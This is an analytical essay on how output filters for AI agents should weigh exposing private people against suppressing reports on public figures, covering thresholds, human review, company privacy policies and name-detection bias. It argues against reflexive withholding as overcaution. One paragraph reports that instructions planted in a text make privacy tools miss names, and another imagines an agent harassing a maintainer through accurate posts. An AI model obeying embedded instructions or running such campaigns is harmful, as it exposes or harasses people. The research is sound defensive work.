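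Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they misjudge one in ten private people and one in ten public figures. The expected cost of a referral is then 0.2 for the reviewer's time, plus 0.1 × 9 × p for the private people they expose and 0.1 × (1 − p) for the public figures they suppress. The total is 0.3 + 0.8p. The review band, which ran from 0.022 to 0.8, now runs from about 0.037 to 0.39. C should now withhold the 50% group without review, because reviewers would expose too many of the private people in it. A developer who doesn't measure reviewers' errors will refer too many people who are probably private.

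The cost of delay depends on the draft. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of referring a case vary from case to case, which suits a filter because news loses value quickly, while a passage about last year's contracts can wait a day. If waiting raises the review cost to 0.7, the band for reliable reviewers narrows to between 0.078 and 0.3. At 0.9 the band disappears, and only the original threshold of 0.1 remains. A long queue likewise raises the review cost of every draft in it. If a reviewer hasn't answered by a fixed deadline, the filter can apply the 0.1 threshold instead of leaving the passage unpublished.

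Referral also depends on the filter being less confident when it is wrong. Hu tested giving a human the half of the texts about which a model was least confident. On the remaining half, Gemma-2-9B's error rate was 8.4%, down from 17.3% on all the texts. OLMo-2-7B still got 24.7% wrong, because it was confident in many of its wrong answers. The test did not include errors by the human reviewers. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how often models that screen for unsafe content are wrong while more than 90% confident. Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate models but did much worse on this measure than the best-calibrated one. A name filter would rarely refer such confident mistakes to reviewers.

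Chow's rule assumes exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work in which the rule performed poorly when the probability estimates were very inaccurate. Developers can instead choose both ends of the band by testing them on labelled drafts, as they can with a single threshold.

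### Capping one error

A developer who doesn't want to set a cost ratio can limit the rate of one error and then make the other as rare as possible. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. For example, the developer might require that the filter expose at most 2% of private people. Filter A exposes 5%, which is over the limit. Filter B exposes 1%, so the developer chooses it and accepts its 1,800 suppressions.

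A cap is practical because an outside auditor can test it, and people can understand a promise that the filter will miss no more than two private people in a hundred. It also doesn't depend on the base rate, as long as private people remain equally easy to recognise. But it doesn't limit the total harm, since missing 2% of private people exposes 20 people out of 1,000 and 20,000 out of a million.

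Setting a cap still requires a judgement about how bad each error is. By choosing B over A, the developer accepts 1,350 more suppressions to prevent 40 exposures, which makes sense only if one exposure is worse than 33.75 suppressions. Someone who thinks one exposure is as bad as 9 suppressions should not set a cap that rules out A.

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) gives a recent example of a cap on false alarms. It describes a small model from Cisco's AI security group that finds 12 kinds of structured identifier, such as phone numbers, email addresses and passport numbers. To compare it with other detectors, Hsu and Berlin ran them all on 100,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. For each detector and kind of identifier, they chose the lowest threshold at which the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the conversations, or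 100 of them. They then measured how many real identifiers each detector found in two other datasets.

Their cap limits how much harmless text the detector flags, which is the opposite error from the one in the 2% example. The number of missed identifiers then depends on how well the detector finds them within that limit. With the cap at 0.1%, the Cisco model found 90.4% of the phone numbers in one dataset. Looser caps of 0.25% and 0.5% raised this to 95.6% and 99.1%.

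These figures allow a rough estimate of how a developer who chooses a cap is weighing missed phone numbers against false alarms. Hsu and Berlin report that phone numbers appear in 0.41% of the conversations, or about 410 of them. If the model detected the same share of phone numbers at each cap as it did in the test dataset, loosening the cap from 0.1% to 0.5% would catch about 36 more and add up to 400 false alarms, or about 11 for each extra number caught. A developer who keeps the stricter cap is therefore treating a missed phone number as less than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. The conversations and the test data are quite different, so the model may well detect a different share, but developers can use the same calculation to check whether a cap fits their own view of how bad each error is.

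The detector doesn't cover names, so it can't tell whether a person is public or private. Its phone category includes the numbers of organisations as well as individuals. Using the same method for a name filter would require real drafts in which people are labelled as public or private. The error rates would also depend on who wrote the labels. At the 0.1% cap, the Cisco model found 85.4% of the tax numbers in one dataset when scored against Cisco's own labels, but the same output scored 39.4% against the dataset's original labels.

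### Tuning by F1 and F2

Developers often choose a threshold by maximising a single score. The simplest is accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, which treats the two errors as equally bad. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 20 of 100 cases are positive and a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. A program that never flags anything is 80% accurate, while one that catches 15 of the 20 positives but raises 30 false alarms is 65% accurate. But if a false alarm costs 1, the first program's errors cost 180 in total and the second's cost 75.

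The F-measures leave out correct decisions to publish, so a filter can't get a high score just because most people are public. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, give the general formula, which for a name filter becomes:

F = (1 + β²) × private people withheld ÷ [(1 + β²) × private people withheld + β² × exposure errors + suppression errors]

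The developer chooses β. In F1, β is 1, so both errors count equally in the formula. In F2, β is 2, so an exposure (a miss) counts four times as much as a suppression (a false alarm).

De Bourcy and colleagues used precision, recall, F1 and F2 to choose settings of OpenAI's Privacy Filter to suit different preferences. The filter's labels cover private information but not public figures. In their model card, they also warn that both missed and excessive redactions can do harm in sensitive work. But a user who takes the setting with the best F2 score accepts somebody else's judgement about how much each error matters, perhaps without noticing.

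The weight of four isn't quite the cost ratio either. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues show that near a score of F, the F-measure weighs errors as if a miss cost 1 + β² − F and a false alarm cost F. For F2, the cost ratio is therefore (5 − F) ÷ F, which is 4 for a perfect filter, 5.25 at a score of 0.8 and 9 at a score of 0.5. For F1, it is 1 for a perfect filter and 3 at a score of 0.5. So the worse a filter performs, the more weight the score gives to misses relative to false alarms, although exposure does a private person the same harm however good the filter is.

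In the 10,000-name example, A has an F1 of 0.79 and an F2 of 0.88, while B has 0.52 and 0.73. A scores higher on both and is the right choice at 9:1. At 50:1, B would do less harm (2,300 against 2,950), but the F1 and F2 scores would stay the same. Including the ratio explicitly in the measure fixes this. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) proposes a cost score that does so for attack detection. For a name filter, the totals in the table above are already such a score.

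### Costs that nobody can measure

Everything so far takes the cost ratio as known, but the available studies of exposure and suppression don't provide it.

A developer can still narrow the range by comparing concrete cases, such as whether publishing one private person's address is worse than blocking five accurate reports about town officials, or 20, or 200. Most people will find some of these comparisons easy, and their answers put bounds on the ratio. If the bounds are 5 and 20, the threshold is between 0.048 and 0.167. The filter can publish below that range and withhold above it, whatever the exact ratio is. Only those who fall within the range need a more precise answer, and they are good candidates for human review.

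Asking about typical cases may give too low a ratio, because E has to be the average harm, including rare disasters. In the earlier example of 1,000 exposures, the average harm was about 5.1 times that of a nuisance call. If a suppression is as bad as one nuisance call, the threshold is 0.16. With ten severe cases instead of five, the threshold is 0.09. Raising the rate of severe harm from 0.5% to 1% would therefore change the decision for everyone whose probability of being a private person is between 0.09 and 0.16.

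When the range is very wide, Lombardo and colleagues suggest giving each possible weight a probability and averaging the results. This is reasonable, but the average depends on which harm serves as the unit. Suppose a developer thinks an exposure is equally likely to be 5 or 100 times as harmful as a suppression. With one suppression as the unit, the harm of an exposure averages 52.5, and B is the better filter. With one exposure as the unit, the harm of a suppression is either 0.2 or 0.01, which averages 0.105. That makes an exposure about 9.5 times as harmful as a suppression, and A is better. To choose between the calculations, the developer has to say which harm is uncertain. If they know roughly how harmful a suppression is but not how harmful an exposure is, the first calculation is the right one.

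### Errors that can't be undone

An exposure is usually permanent, while a filter can release a withheld passage later. E should already include the lasting harm, so raising E because exposure is permanent would count that harm twice. Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution only when waiting may bring new information. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in the 1970s about developing wild land. If a government builds now and the land turns out to be valuable, it can't restore it. Waiting lets the government still choose between building and preserving the land, and the benefit of keeping that choice is now known as option value.

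Suppose a person has an 8% chance of being private, and exposing a private person does nine times as much harm as suppressing a report about a public one. If we count the harm of a wrongful suppression as 1, publishing now has an expected harm of 0.72 and withholding permanently has an expected harm of 0.92, so the threshold rule favors publishing. But if tomorrow's council minutes will show whether she holds a public post, the filter can wait and make the right decision then. If a day's delay loses a tenth of the report's value when she is public, waiting has an expected harm of only 0.92 × 0.1 = 0.092, about 0.63 less than publishing now.

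That depends on whether the minutes settle the question. If there is only a 10% chance that they will, her status will probably be just as unclear tomorrow, and the filter will publish anyway, a day late. The expected cost is then 0.092 + 0.9 × 0.72, or about 0.74, which is slightly worse than publishing now. In this example, waiting is better only if the chance of learning her status is above about 13%. A filter gains nothing by holding a passage without looking for more information.

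Withholding can be permanent too. If tomorrow is election day and the delay would remove 90% of the report's value, the loss from waiting is 0.83 even if the minutes are certain to settle the matter, so publishing now is better. In many cases, option value favours withholding because exposure is harder to reverse, but the filter's developer has to compare what each choice rules out.

### Trading one person's safety against many small benefits

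Some people will reject the whole calculation. Choosing A over B exposes 40 more private people so that readers can have 1,350 more passages about public figures. If 5 in 1,000 exposures end in an assault or a forced move, as in the earlier example, that adds one such case for every five batches of 10,000 names. They object that no number of residents saving $10 each on a roads contract can justify an assault on someone who gets nothing from the trade and never agreed to it. In their view, adding up the small benefits hides how much more serious the victim's complaint is than any single resident's.

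The objection, taken as an absolute rule, would stop the agent from naming anyone. If exposure is never worth the risk, E is infinite and the threshold is zero, but no filter can be completely certain that a name belongs to a public figure. Even a report about a president could harm a private person with the same name. When p is 2%, the chance that publishing leads to severe harm is 0.02 × 0.005, or 1 in 10,000. Someone who accepts that risk for the sake of a useful report is trading some safety for information, though perhaps on much stricter terms than the formula's.

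Publishing can also have large benefits for particular people. An accurate report that names a care-home manager who hits residents may save some of them from further assaults. Withholding it to protect the manager from a small risk of misclassification would leave those residents in danger, and they didn't agree to that trade either. When serious harm is possible on both sides, someone who refuses to compare the harms is still choosing between them.

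The objection is still a good reason not to let trivial benefits add up without limit. A developer can leave idle curiosity out of S and count only information that readers could use, for example to vote or to challenge a decision. The developer can also combine the two methods by setting a cap on exposures that no amount of public benefit can override, then using the cost rule to choose among the filters that meet it. With a cap of 2%, this leads to B, and anyone who defends the cap should also be prepared to defend the 1,350 additional suppressions. A filter can often avoid this trade-off by editing the passage. If the draft about the roads official also contains her home address, removing the address protects her from most of the danger, and residents can still learn who awarded the contracts.

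## Should a home address and official conduct face the same threshold?

Suppose a filter estimates a 60% chance that the roads official is a private person. At a threshold of 10%, it withholds everything about her, including the contracts. The same filter checks a draft that gives a senator's home address. It recognises the senator and estimates a 0.1% chance that she is private, so it publishes the address.

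Both results are bad, and no single threshold can fix them, because it would have to be above 0.6 to let the contracts through and below 0.001 to hold back the senator's address. The harm from an error depends on the statement as well as the person. Publishing the senator's address could help an attacker find her, and few readers have a legitimate use for it. A report that a minor official has misused public money is valuable to taxpayers, however obscure the official is.

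### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, on which RedactionBench is based, helps to explain the difference. Nissenbaum judges a flow of information by whether it fits the norms of its setting, not by whether the information is public or private. She describes a flow by five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it passes, for example in confidence or because a law requires disclosure.

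A patient may tell a doctor in confidence about a drinking problem. The doctor can tell a specialist who is treating the patient and stay within the norms of medicine, but giving the same information to the patient's employer would break the confidence.

The roads official's contracts and her home address come from settings with very different norms. Towns publish contracts so that people can check them, and passing the details to more residents serves that purpose. The town's payroll office may have her address so that it can mail her tax forms. An agent that publishes the address gives it to strangers who have no part in that arrangement.

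Nissenbaum adds a second step because a theory that only defended existing norms would condemn every new kind of publication. Breaking with custom counts against a flow of information at first, but people should accept the flow if it serves the setting's purposes better than the old practice did. An agent that summarises ten years of contracts, which residents rarely did by hand, probably passes this test, but an agent that works out where the official's children go to school fails it.

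An output filter can apply only part of the theory. Anyone can read text on the open web for as long as copies last, so the recipient is always the same. From the draft, the filter can usually tell whom a statement is about and what kind of information it contains, but seldom how the agent got it. A sentence about the official's divorce reads the same whether the agent found it in a court record or in its operator's inbox. The theory also provides no numbers, so a developer still has to decide how much weight to give each error.

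### OpenAI and Anthropic's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. They should refuse requests for "private or sensitive information" about people, even if it is available online. For public figures, they should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to do harm. In one example, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The model should give her office contact details but not her personal mobile number. OpenAI also lists a blanket refusal of the request for a phone number and email address as a violation, so it explicitly treats this suppression error as a failure.

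In another example, OpenAI wants the model to list estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details, though most of them are presumably not public figures. A model may therefore give out an obscure person's business number but not a mayor's private one. OpenAI's rule depends mainly on the kind of information, with some extra room for public figures. Its privacy section sets no default for someone who may or may not be a public figure.

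A filter on what an agent publishes shouldn't treat personal details as safe just because the operator supplied them. One of OpenAI's exceptions lets a model turn an alumni directory that the user has uploaded into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that this adds minimal risk because the user already has the material. That is true when the spreadsheet goes back to the same user, but not when an agent posts it on a website, where strangers can see it.

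The privacy rules in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* don't distinguish between public figures and private people. They prohibit misusing private information, such as "non-public contact details" and health data, and compiling dossiers on people to harass or harm them, as in doxxing. The same facts may therefore be acceptable in one draft and forbidden in another, depending on the user's purpose. The surveillance rules exempt journalism unless someone uses it for a prohibited purpose.

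A filter could apply these rules without deciding whether someone is a public or private person, but it would have to judge purpose, which may be harder to see in a draft. Anthropic makes users responsible for what their agents do. Its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) gives tracking people's online activities without notification or consent as an example of a prohibited use. The current usage policy takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page in ConductAtlas' third-party archive.

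Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude, relies more on judgement. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh privacy and "freedom from undue surveillance" against the right to access information, among other values. How much a harm weighs depends partly on how likely and reversible it is, how many people it affects, and whether the information is freely available anyway. The listed factors also include consent and vulnerability, but not fame. Anthropic also warns Claude never to see an unhelpful response as automatically safe, which is a reason not to withhold every doubtful name.

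The constitution also says that fixed rules make most sense when errors are severe enough that predictability is critical, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. By that reasoning, a home address is a good candidate for a fixed rule, because an error could be severe and a stalker has a motive to invent a story that justifies an exception. Official conduct is a weaker candidate, because whether a report on it is fair depends much more on the details.

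### Meta and propella-1's rules

Meta allows more critical discussion of public figures than of private individuals because it wants open discussion of people who are in the news or have a large public audience, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. On that reasoning alone, the roads official might count as private, because she is not in the news and has no large public audience.

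Meta also has a group in between. Facebook's *Definition of Public Figures* (2021), a set of slides from the company's policy forum, recommended a category of "limited scope public figures" for people who are known mainly for human rights activism or journalism, or who became famous involuntarily. Someone who is both an activist and an actor doesn't qualify, because their fame is broader. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) explains the extra protection by saying that not everyone in the public eye chooses to be a public figure. That reason fits crime victims better than journalists, who usually choose to publish under their own names. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered a post that joked about a woman's injuries from a violent attack. Meta had removed the post because it treated the woman as a limited scope public figure,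 and its rules protected such people from that kind of mockery.

Meta assigns this category by what made the person famous, so a journalist has the same extra protection whether a post is about her reporting or her private life. For the limited-purpose public figure of American law, by contrast, a court asks whether the statement concerns the controversy that made the person public.

Meta combines these groups with rules about information. Its *Bullying and Harassment* policy bans threats to release anyone's private phone number, home address or medical records, whether the person is a senator or a private citizen. Meta also bans claims about the sexual activity of private adults and limited scope public figures, but it exempts criminal allegations, so an accusation of sexual assault can stay up while gossip about an affair can't. The 2021 slides give no formula for deciding who has limited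 scope status and leave each case to Meta's policy staff. An automatic filter would need either a formula or access to those staff.

*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes small language models that label documents so that developers can choose what to train other models on. One of the 18 labels records whether a document contains personally identifiable information. The labelling guide accepts the names of public figures and officials but flags those of private individuals. It treats most other details according to their type, flagging physical addresses, phone numbers and medical information about identifiable people, with no stated exception for the famous.

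The guide's examples of public people are politicians, celebrities and chief executives. It also counts officials as public, so a model using it would handle the roads official correctly if it identified her job. An open-source maintainer is harder to classify. The closest comparison in the guide may be academic authors, whose names and institutional emails it usually allows.

The label has only two values, so a model must pick one even when it can't determine someone's status. The same guide allows "indeterminate" for a document's regional focus. The label also covers the whole document, so a long report on a minister that names one private witness gets the same flag as a leaked database. This may be acceptable when a developer is selecting from billions of documents, but an output filter has to identify which sentence to remove.

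| Rules | Do they grade people? | Do they grade information? | What if status is unclear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec | Partly, with more room for public figures | Yes | The privacy section sets no default |
| Anthropic, usage policy | Not by public or private status | Yes, together with the user's purpose | Status doesn't affect the privacy rules |
| Anthropic, constitution | By consent and vulnerability | By the harm it could do and its availability | Claude weighs the case, and refusing isn't automatically safe |
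| Meta, harassment policy | Yes | Yes | Staff decide limited scope status case by case, under the 2021 proposal |
| Idahl and colleagues, labelling guide | Yes, for names | Yes, for contact and medical details | The model must still answer yes or no |

### Illustrative thresholds for four kinds of statement

None of these rules specifies how much worse one error is than the other. The losses in the next table are illustrative, with one unit equal to the loss from withholding a public figure's home address.

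| Kind of statement | Exposure cost (E) | Suppression cost (S) | Cost ratio (E ÷ S) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home address | 99 | 1 | 99 | 0.01 |
| Health or family | 38 | 2 | 19 | 0.05 |
| Professional conduct | 15 | 5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Use of public power | 20 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The roads official has a 60% chance of being private, which is above the first threshold and below the last, so the filter withholds her address and publishes the contracts. Exposure does more harm in the last row than in the row above it, because an accusation of corruption can ruin a private person whom the agent has mistaken for an official. The threshold is still much higher because the harm from suppression rises even more.

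These thresholds still don't protect the senator. Her 0.1% chance of being private is below even 0.01, so the filter publishes her address. The formula fails here because it assumes that publishing a fact about a public figure does no harm. Let H be the harm that publication does to a person who is public. Publishing then has an expected cost of p × E + (1 − p) × H, while withholding still costs (1 − p) × S. If H is smaller than S, the filter should

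withhold when p > (S − H) ÷ (E + S − H)

If H is at least as large as S, withholding is never worse than publishing, whatever the person's status. For the senator's address, suppose H is 30. Publishing it then does harm of at least 30, and withholding it does harm of at most 1. The filter doesn't need to estimate her status, so a rule against publishing home addresses gives the same result.

The filter should also withhold a public figure's illness if H is 5 and S is 2. But if a head of government has had a stroke and can no longer govern, S might be 50, because voters need this information, unlike the first illness, to judge who is running the country. The threshold is then 45 ÷ 83, or about 0.54, and the filter publishes the report because its estimated probability that she is public is close to 1.

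### A draft about a maintainer

Suppose an agent's code has just been turned down by Lindqvist, an invented volunteer who maintains a free software library. The agent drafts four sentences about him:

1. "Lindqvist closed my request without running the tests."
2. "He did it because better programmers frighten him."
3. "He left university after a breakdown in 2014."
4. "He lives at 18 Harbour Street."

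The filter makes a single estimate of the chance that Lindqvist is private even in his role as maintainer. The next table shows what it should do if that estimate is 40% or 10%.

| Sentence | Kind of statement | 40% chance of being private | 10% chance of being private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Code decision | Professional conduct | Withhold | Publish |
| 2. Guessed motive | Unsupported claim | Withhold | Withhold |
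| 3. Personal history | Health | Withhold | Withhold |
| 4. Address | Home address | Withhold | Withhold |

Only the decision to withhold the first sentence depends on his status, because the threshold for professional conduct is 0.25. Withholding it at 40% may be too cautious, since he made the decision in a public thread and the draft adds little to what readers can see there. If the developer reduces E from 15 to 5, the threshold rises to 0.5 and the sentence passes at both estimates. If the sentence is false, the agent should correct it whatever his status.

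The agent has no evidence of what frightens Lindqvist, so readers lose nothing useful if the filter removes the guess in the second sentence. A filter based only on subject might classify that sentence as professional conduct and publish it at 10%. A ban on all discussion of motives would go too far, since writers often have good reason to ask why a minister made a decision. If Lindqvist sold a competing product, the agent could report this and let readers consider whether it influenced him.

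The third sentence is unrelated to the library, and the fixed rule covers the fourth. Even if Lindqvist became famous for his software, users would not need his medical history or address any more than they do now. The filter can handle a limited-purpose public figure by treating the statements differently, without a third label for people.

### Facts of more than one kind

Many statements fit more than one row of the table. "She gave four contracts to her brother's firm" is about both family and public power. If there is a 60% chance that she is a private person, the filter would withhold the sentence under the family threshold but publish it under the public-power threshold. The family tie makes the contracts suspicious, so removing only the word "brother's" would make them look ordinary. A developer could apply the public-power threshold to any fact needed to report the official conduct,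 and stricter rules to the rest. The filter would then publish the relationship but not the brother's illness. If the draft named the brother, the filter would also need a separate estimate of whether he is a private person.

An address can also be evidence about official conduct. A councillor may have to live in the district she represents, and Kratovil v. New Brunswick arose after a reporter found that a police director lived far from the city he served. A filter can often remove the street and leave the town, so readers learn where the official lives but can't find the house. Readers then can't check the claim themselves, but the agent's operator could give the full address privately to an editor or an election authority, who could check it for them.

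### Errors from finer rules

A filter with four thresholds has to classify each statement, and it will sometimes make mistakes. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of being private. With a single threshold of 0.1, the filter withholds everything about her. For a statement about her use of public power, the expected loss from withholding it is 0.7 × 80 = 56, while the expected loss from publishing it is 0.3 × 20 = 6. Using four thresholds therefore reduces the expected loss by 50 each time the filter classifies such a statement correctly.

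If the filter misclassifies her address as a statement about public power, it publishes the address. Ignoring any harm to her if she is public, the expected loss from publishing is 0.3 × 99 = 29.7, compared with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from withholding. Each such error therefore adds 29 to the expected loss.

Suppose the drafts contain only addresses and statements about public power, in equal numbers, and the filter mistakes each for the other equally often. The finer rules then do less harm than the single threshold as long as the filter mislabels less than about 63% of the statements. If addresses are a hundred times as common as statements about public power, that limit falls to about 1.7%.

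A developer can avoid many of the worst mistakes by first searching the draft for addresses and phone numbers, which often have recognisable formats, and removing them however the filter labels the sentence. Health and family matters are harder to detect. "She has been away since March" could describe an illness or an official who isn't doing her job, and distinguishing the two may require the rest of the draft or a human reviewer.

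### Campaigns built from permitted facts

An agent can also harass someone with statements that would each pass the filter. Suppose it posts about Lindqvist every day for a month, each time about a different request he closed. Every post is accurate and concerns only his professional conduct. Thirty posts like this could still drive a volunteer away from the project, and people who search for his name may find little else.

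Anthropic's usage policy prohibits bullying and harassment, whether or not the statements involved are true. But a filter that checks only the current draft can't detect that it is the agent's thirtieth about the same person. It would need a record of what the agent has already published about them. Meta described a similar difficulty in 2021, when it wrote that it would need additional information or context to enforce its new rules against coordinated harassment. Its example was a state-sponsored organisation that uses private groups to organise mass posting on dissidents' profiles.

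A developer could limit how many posts an agent may publish about one person in a month. The limit would have to be higher for people with public power, because a residents' group might have good reason to publish thirty accurate posts about a mayor before an election. The filter would again have to estimate the person's status, even if every fact in the posts were harmless on its own. A limit on each agent also wouldn't stop thirty agents from publishing one post each.

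## Whose names does the classifier get wrong most often?

An output filter uses a classifier to estimate whether someone is a private person. The classifier can check whether the person has an encyclopedia entry, count the news reports that mention them, look for a job title in the draft, or rely on what the underlying model learned about them in training. Each of these signals is wrong more often for some people than for others.

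### Fame and power

Encyclopedia entries, news mentions and model memory all depend on how much people have written about someone, which is only loosely related to how much power that person has. A woman who owns a third of a town's rented homes through a little-known company may never appear in the news. A district governor may be on local Hausa-language radio every day but hardly appear in written English. A classifier trained mainly on English text would probably treat both as private, and the filter would suppress legitimate reports about them.

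Counting mentions also makes people without power look like public figures. A murder victim, a film star's teenage daughter and a man whose fall at a wedding became a popular video may each have thousands of mentions. None of them sought the attention, and strangers may already be looking for them.

A job title is better evidence of power, because a head of roads has the same duties whether or not anyone writes about her. But the draft may not mention her job, and titles can mislead, since "director" can mean the head of a national agency or the owner of a two-person company.

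Staufer and colleagues compared eight models' answers about 100 public figures with extensive Wikipedia coverage and 100 invented names. The answers were generally more consistent for the public figures, so a filter could treat consistency as a sign of fame. However, the test included nobody in between, such as a town's mayor, and models sometimes gave consistent answers about people who don't exist. Small models also did much worse on facts about the public figures, with an F1 score of 0.16 for Ministral 8B against 0.54 for Grok-3. A developer who wants to check every draft cheaply will probably use a small model, and no model can identify from memory an official who took office after its training ended.

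### Women's biographies on Wikipedia

A Wikipedia entry looks like a more careful signal, because human editors decide who is notable based on whether reliable, independent sources have covered the person in depth. Any editor can nominate an article for deletion, and others then discuss whether to keep it.

In *Ms. Categorized*, Tripodi (2021) studied 22,174 biographies that editors nominated for deletion on English Wikipedia between January 2017 and February 2020. Biographies of women rose from 16.83% to 18.25% of all biographies over that period, but they made up more than 25% of nominations every month, and 41% in April 2017.

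After discussion, editors kept about 25% of the nominated women's biographies and 17% of the men's. Tripodi counts these as people the nominators wrongly judged not notable. If women were the subjects of 18% of all biographies and 25% of those nominated, a woman's biography was about 1.5 times as likely as a man's to be nominated, and about 2.2 times as likely to be nominated and then kept.

The articles' defenders may explain part of the difference in keep rates. Tripodi describes how Women in Red, a volunteer project that writes missing biographies of women, uses a bot to alert its members when someone nominates one of their articles for deletion, so they can add sources before the discussion ends. Many women's biographies were also new, and short new articles are easier to challenge.

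Huq and Ciampaglia (2024), in *Survival of the Notable*, followed nearly two million Wikipedia biographies from their creation, using data from 2001 to 2023. Controlling for whether the subject was alive and how old Wikipedia was when the article appeared, they found that editors nominated women's biographies for deletion 26% faster than men's. Of the nominated biographies, 45.9% of women's and 52.4% of men's were deleted. Martini (2024), in *Notable enough?*, likewise found that editors on German Wikipedia in 2020 questioned women's biographies more often but did not delete them more often.

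The physicist Donna Strickland had no Wikipedia entry when she won a Nobel Prize in 2018. An editor had flagged her biography for deletion within six minutes of its creation in 2014. The two men who shared the prize with her had had entries since 2005. On the morning of the announcement, a filter that relied on Wikipedia would have treated the men as public and Strickland as private.

A filter could also find the wrong article. When editors merge a biography into another page or redirect it there, readers who look up the name land on that page. Huq and Ciampaglia found that about 20% of decisions to merge or redirect women's biographies led to a man's biography, while fewer than 2% of those for men's biographies led to a woman's. A filter that follows the redirect might then judge a woman by her husband's or colleague's status.

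Adding a web search may not correct the problem. Wikipedia editors use search results to check whether good sources cover a person. Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi found in *“Too Soon” to Count?* that this test predicted whether editors would keep the pages of white male academics. Women and people of colour were more likely to lose their pages even when their online presence was equal or greater. A classifier trained on editors' past decisions could learn the same inconsistency.

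### Newer data on Wikipedia

Women's share of English Wikipedia biographies had reached 20.38% by June 2026, according to WikiProject Women in Red. That figure alone can't show how much bias remains, because nobody knows what share of all notable people are women. A better method is to list everyone in a profession and check who has an entry.

*Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study by Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar of which biology professors have Wikipedia biographies, covering 5,825 professors at major US research universities. Women were less likely than men to have a biography until 2018. The gap reversed in 2022, and by 2024 women were 25% more likely to have one. Women in Red members had written 78 of the 163 women's biographies created since 2015. The women with biographies had fewer publications and citations than the men, which suggests that men now needed a stronger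 research record to get one.

If a developer had adjusted a filter in 2018 to favour women without entries, that correction would therefore have been wrong for biologists by 2024. Other professions may not have changed in the same way. A survey of 1,839 professors in Germany, which Bayer reviews in the same article, found that women in science and technology were more likely than men to have an entry, but found no such difference in other fields.

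The larger problem for a filter is that few people have Wikipedia entries. WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers to Have a Wikipedia Biography* (2026) reports that 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men had one. A filter that required an entry would treat more than nine in ten of these professors as private, even in a report on how they ran a publicly funded laboratory. In the German survey, social media activity and networking predicted who had an entry, but numbers of articles and awards did not. The lack of an entry is therefore weak evidence that a person is private, though having one is some evidence that they are public.

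### Names that detectors miss

Because a filter lets through any name it misses, gaps in name detection mainly cause exposure errors.

In the model card for OpenAI's Privacy Filter, de Bourcy and colleagues warn that the model may miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions, initials and references with many honorifics. They report recall by language only for all of the model's labels combined, not for names alone. In synthetic text in 13 languages, recall ranged from 80.1% in Hausa to 93.1% in Portuguese. In another test, with a clue before each item, recall was 95.6% in English and between 71.5% and 82.1% in 11 other languages. The card also gives 86.3% for what appears to be the same English test, so the gap between English and the other languages may be smaller.

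*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors, including Privacy Filter, on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. The two large language models did best in every language. They were also much better at finding shortened details, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an identity number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84% of these, while Microsoft's Presidio found 2%. The detectors still had difficulty with parts of names, even where overall scores were higher.

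Even large models have trouble recognising names that resemble other words. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from a place, organisation, mineral, bacterium or syndrome. They put each name into short texts that could describe either a person or a thing. For example, models took "traces of Adomite" to refer to a substance, although Adomite is a surname. Across 12 models, recall was 20–40% lower for these names than for 200 popular American first names. Newer models still made these errors, but the texts were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary drafts should cause fewer misses.

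Instructions inside a text can make a privacy tool more likely to miss ambiguous names. In one of Pham and colleagues' examples, the writer asks for help rephrasing a passage and adds that the word "Adomite" must stay intact. A privacy tool may follow that request instead of treating it as part of the text to redact. In Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to summarise conversations with Claude, such instructions made ambiguous names up to four times as likely to get through.

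Pham and colleagues grouped names by spelling, not ethnicity. Two older studies did compare ethnic groups:

- *Behind the Mask* (2022) tested three masking tools and found that they often missed names associated with Asian and Pacific Islander people. Two of the tools also showed significant gaps between Black-associated and white-associated names. Names not strongly associated with one gender had the highest error rates.
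- *In the Name of Fairness* (2023) tested tools on clinical records. Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's services all found white and Hispanic names more reliably than Black and Asian ones. Every tool did at least as well on women's names as on men's.

How common a name is doesn't fully explain these gaps, because *Behind the Mask* still found one between Asian and white names after controlling for frequency. The gaps also varied by dataset, so a developer can't apply a correction from these studies to an agent's drafts. Amazon's tool, for example, did badly on Asian and Pacific Islander names in one dataset but not in another.

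*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a tool that ranks job applications, found that the tool failed to detect any name with a middle initial, such as "Ada K. Lovelace". After a fix, the tool removed 96.6% of surnames from 300 CVs. A developer who had tested only names without initials would have missed the fault.

These detection gaps can combine with poor news coverage to harm the same community in two ways. A filter that misses a villager's unfamiliar name may let an agent reveal her illness. The same filter may detect her governor's name but, because it has little text about him, treat him as a private person and withhold a report on his spending.

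### People with the same name

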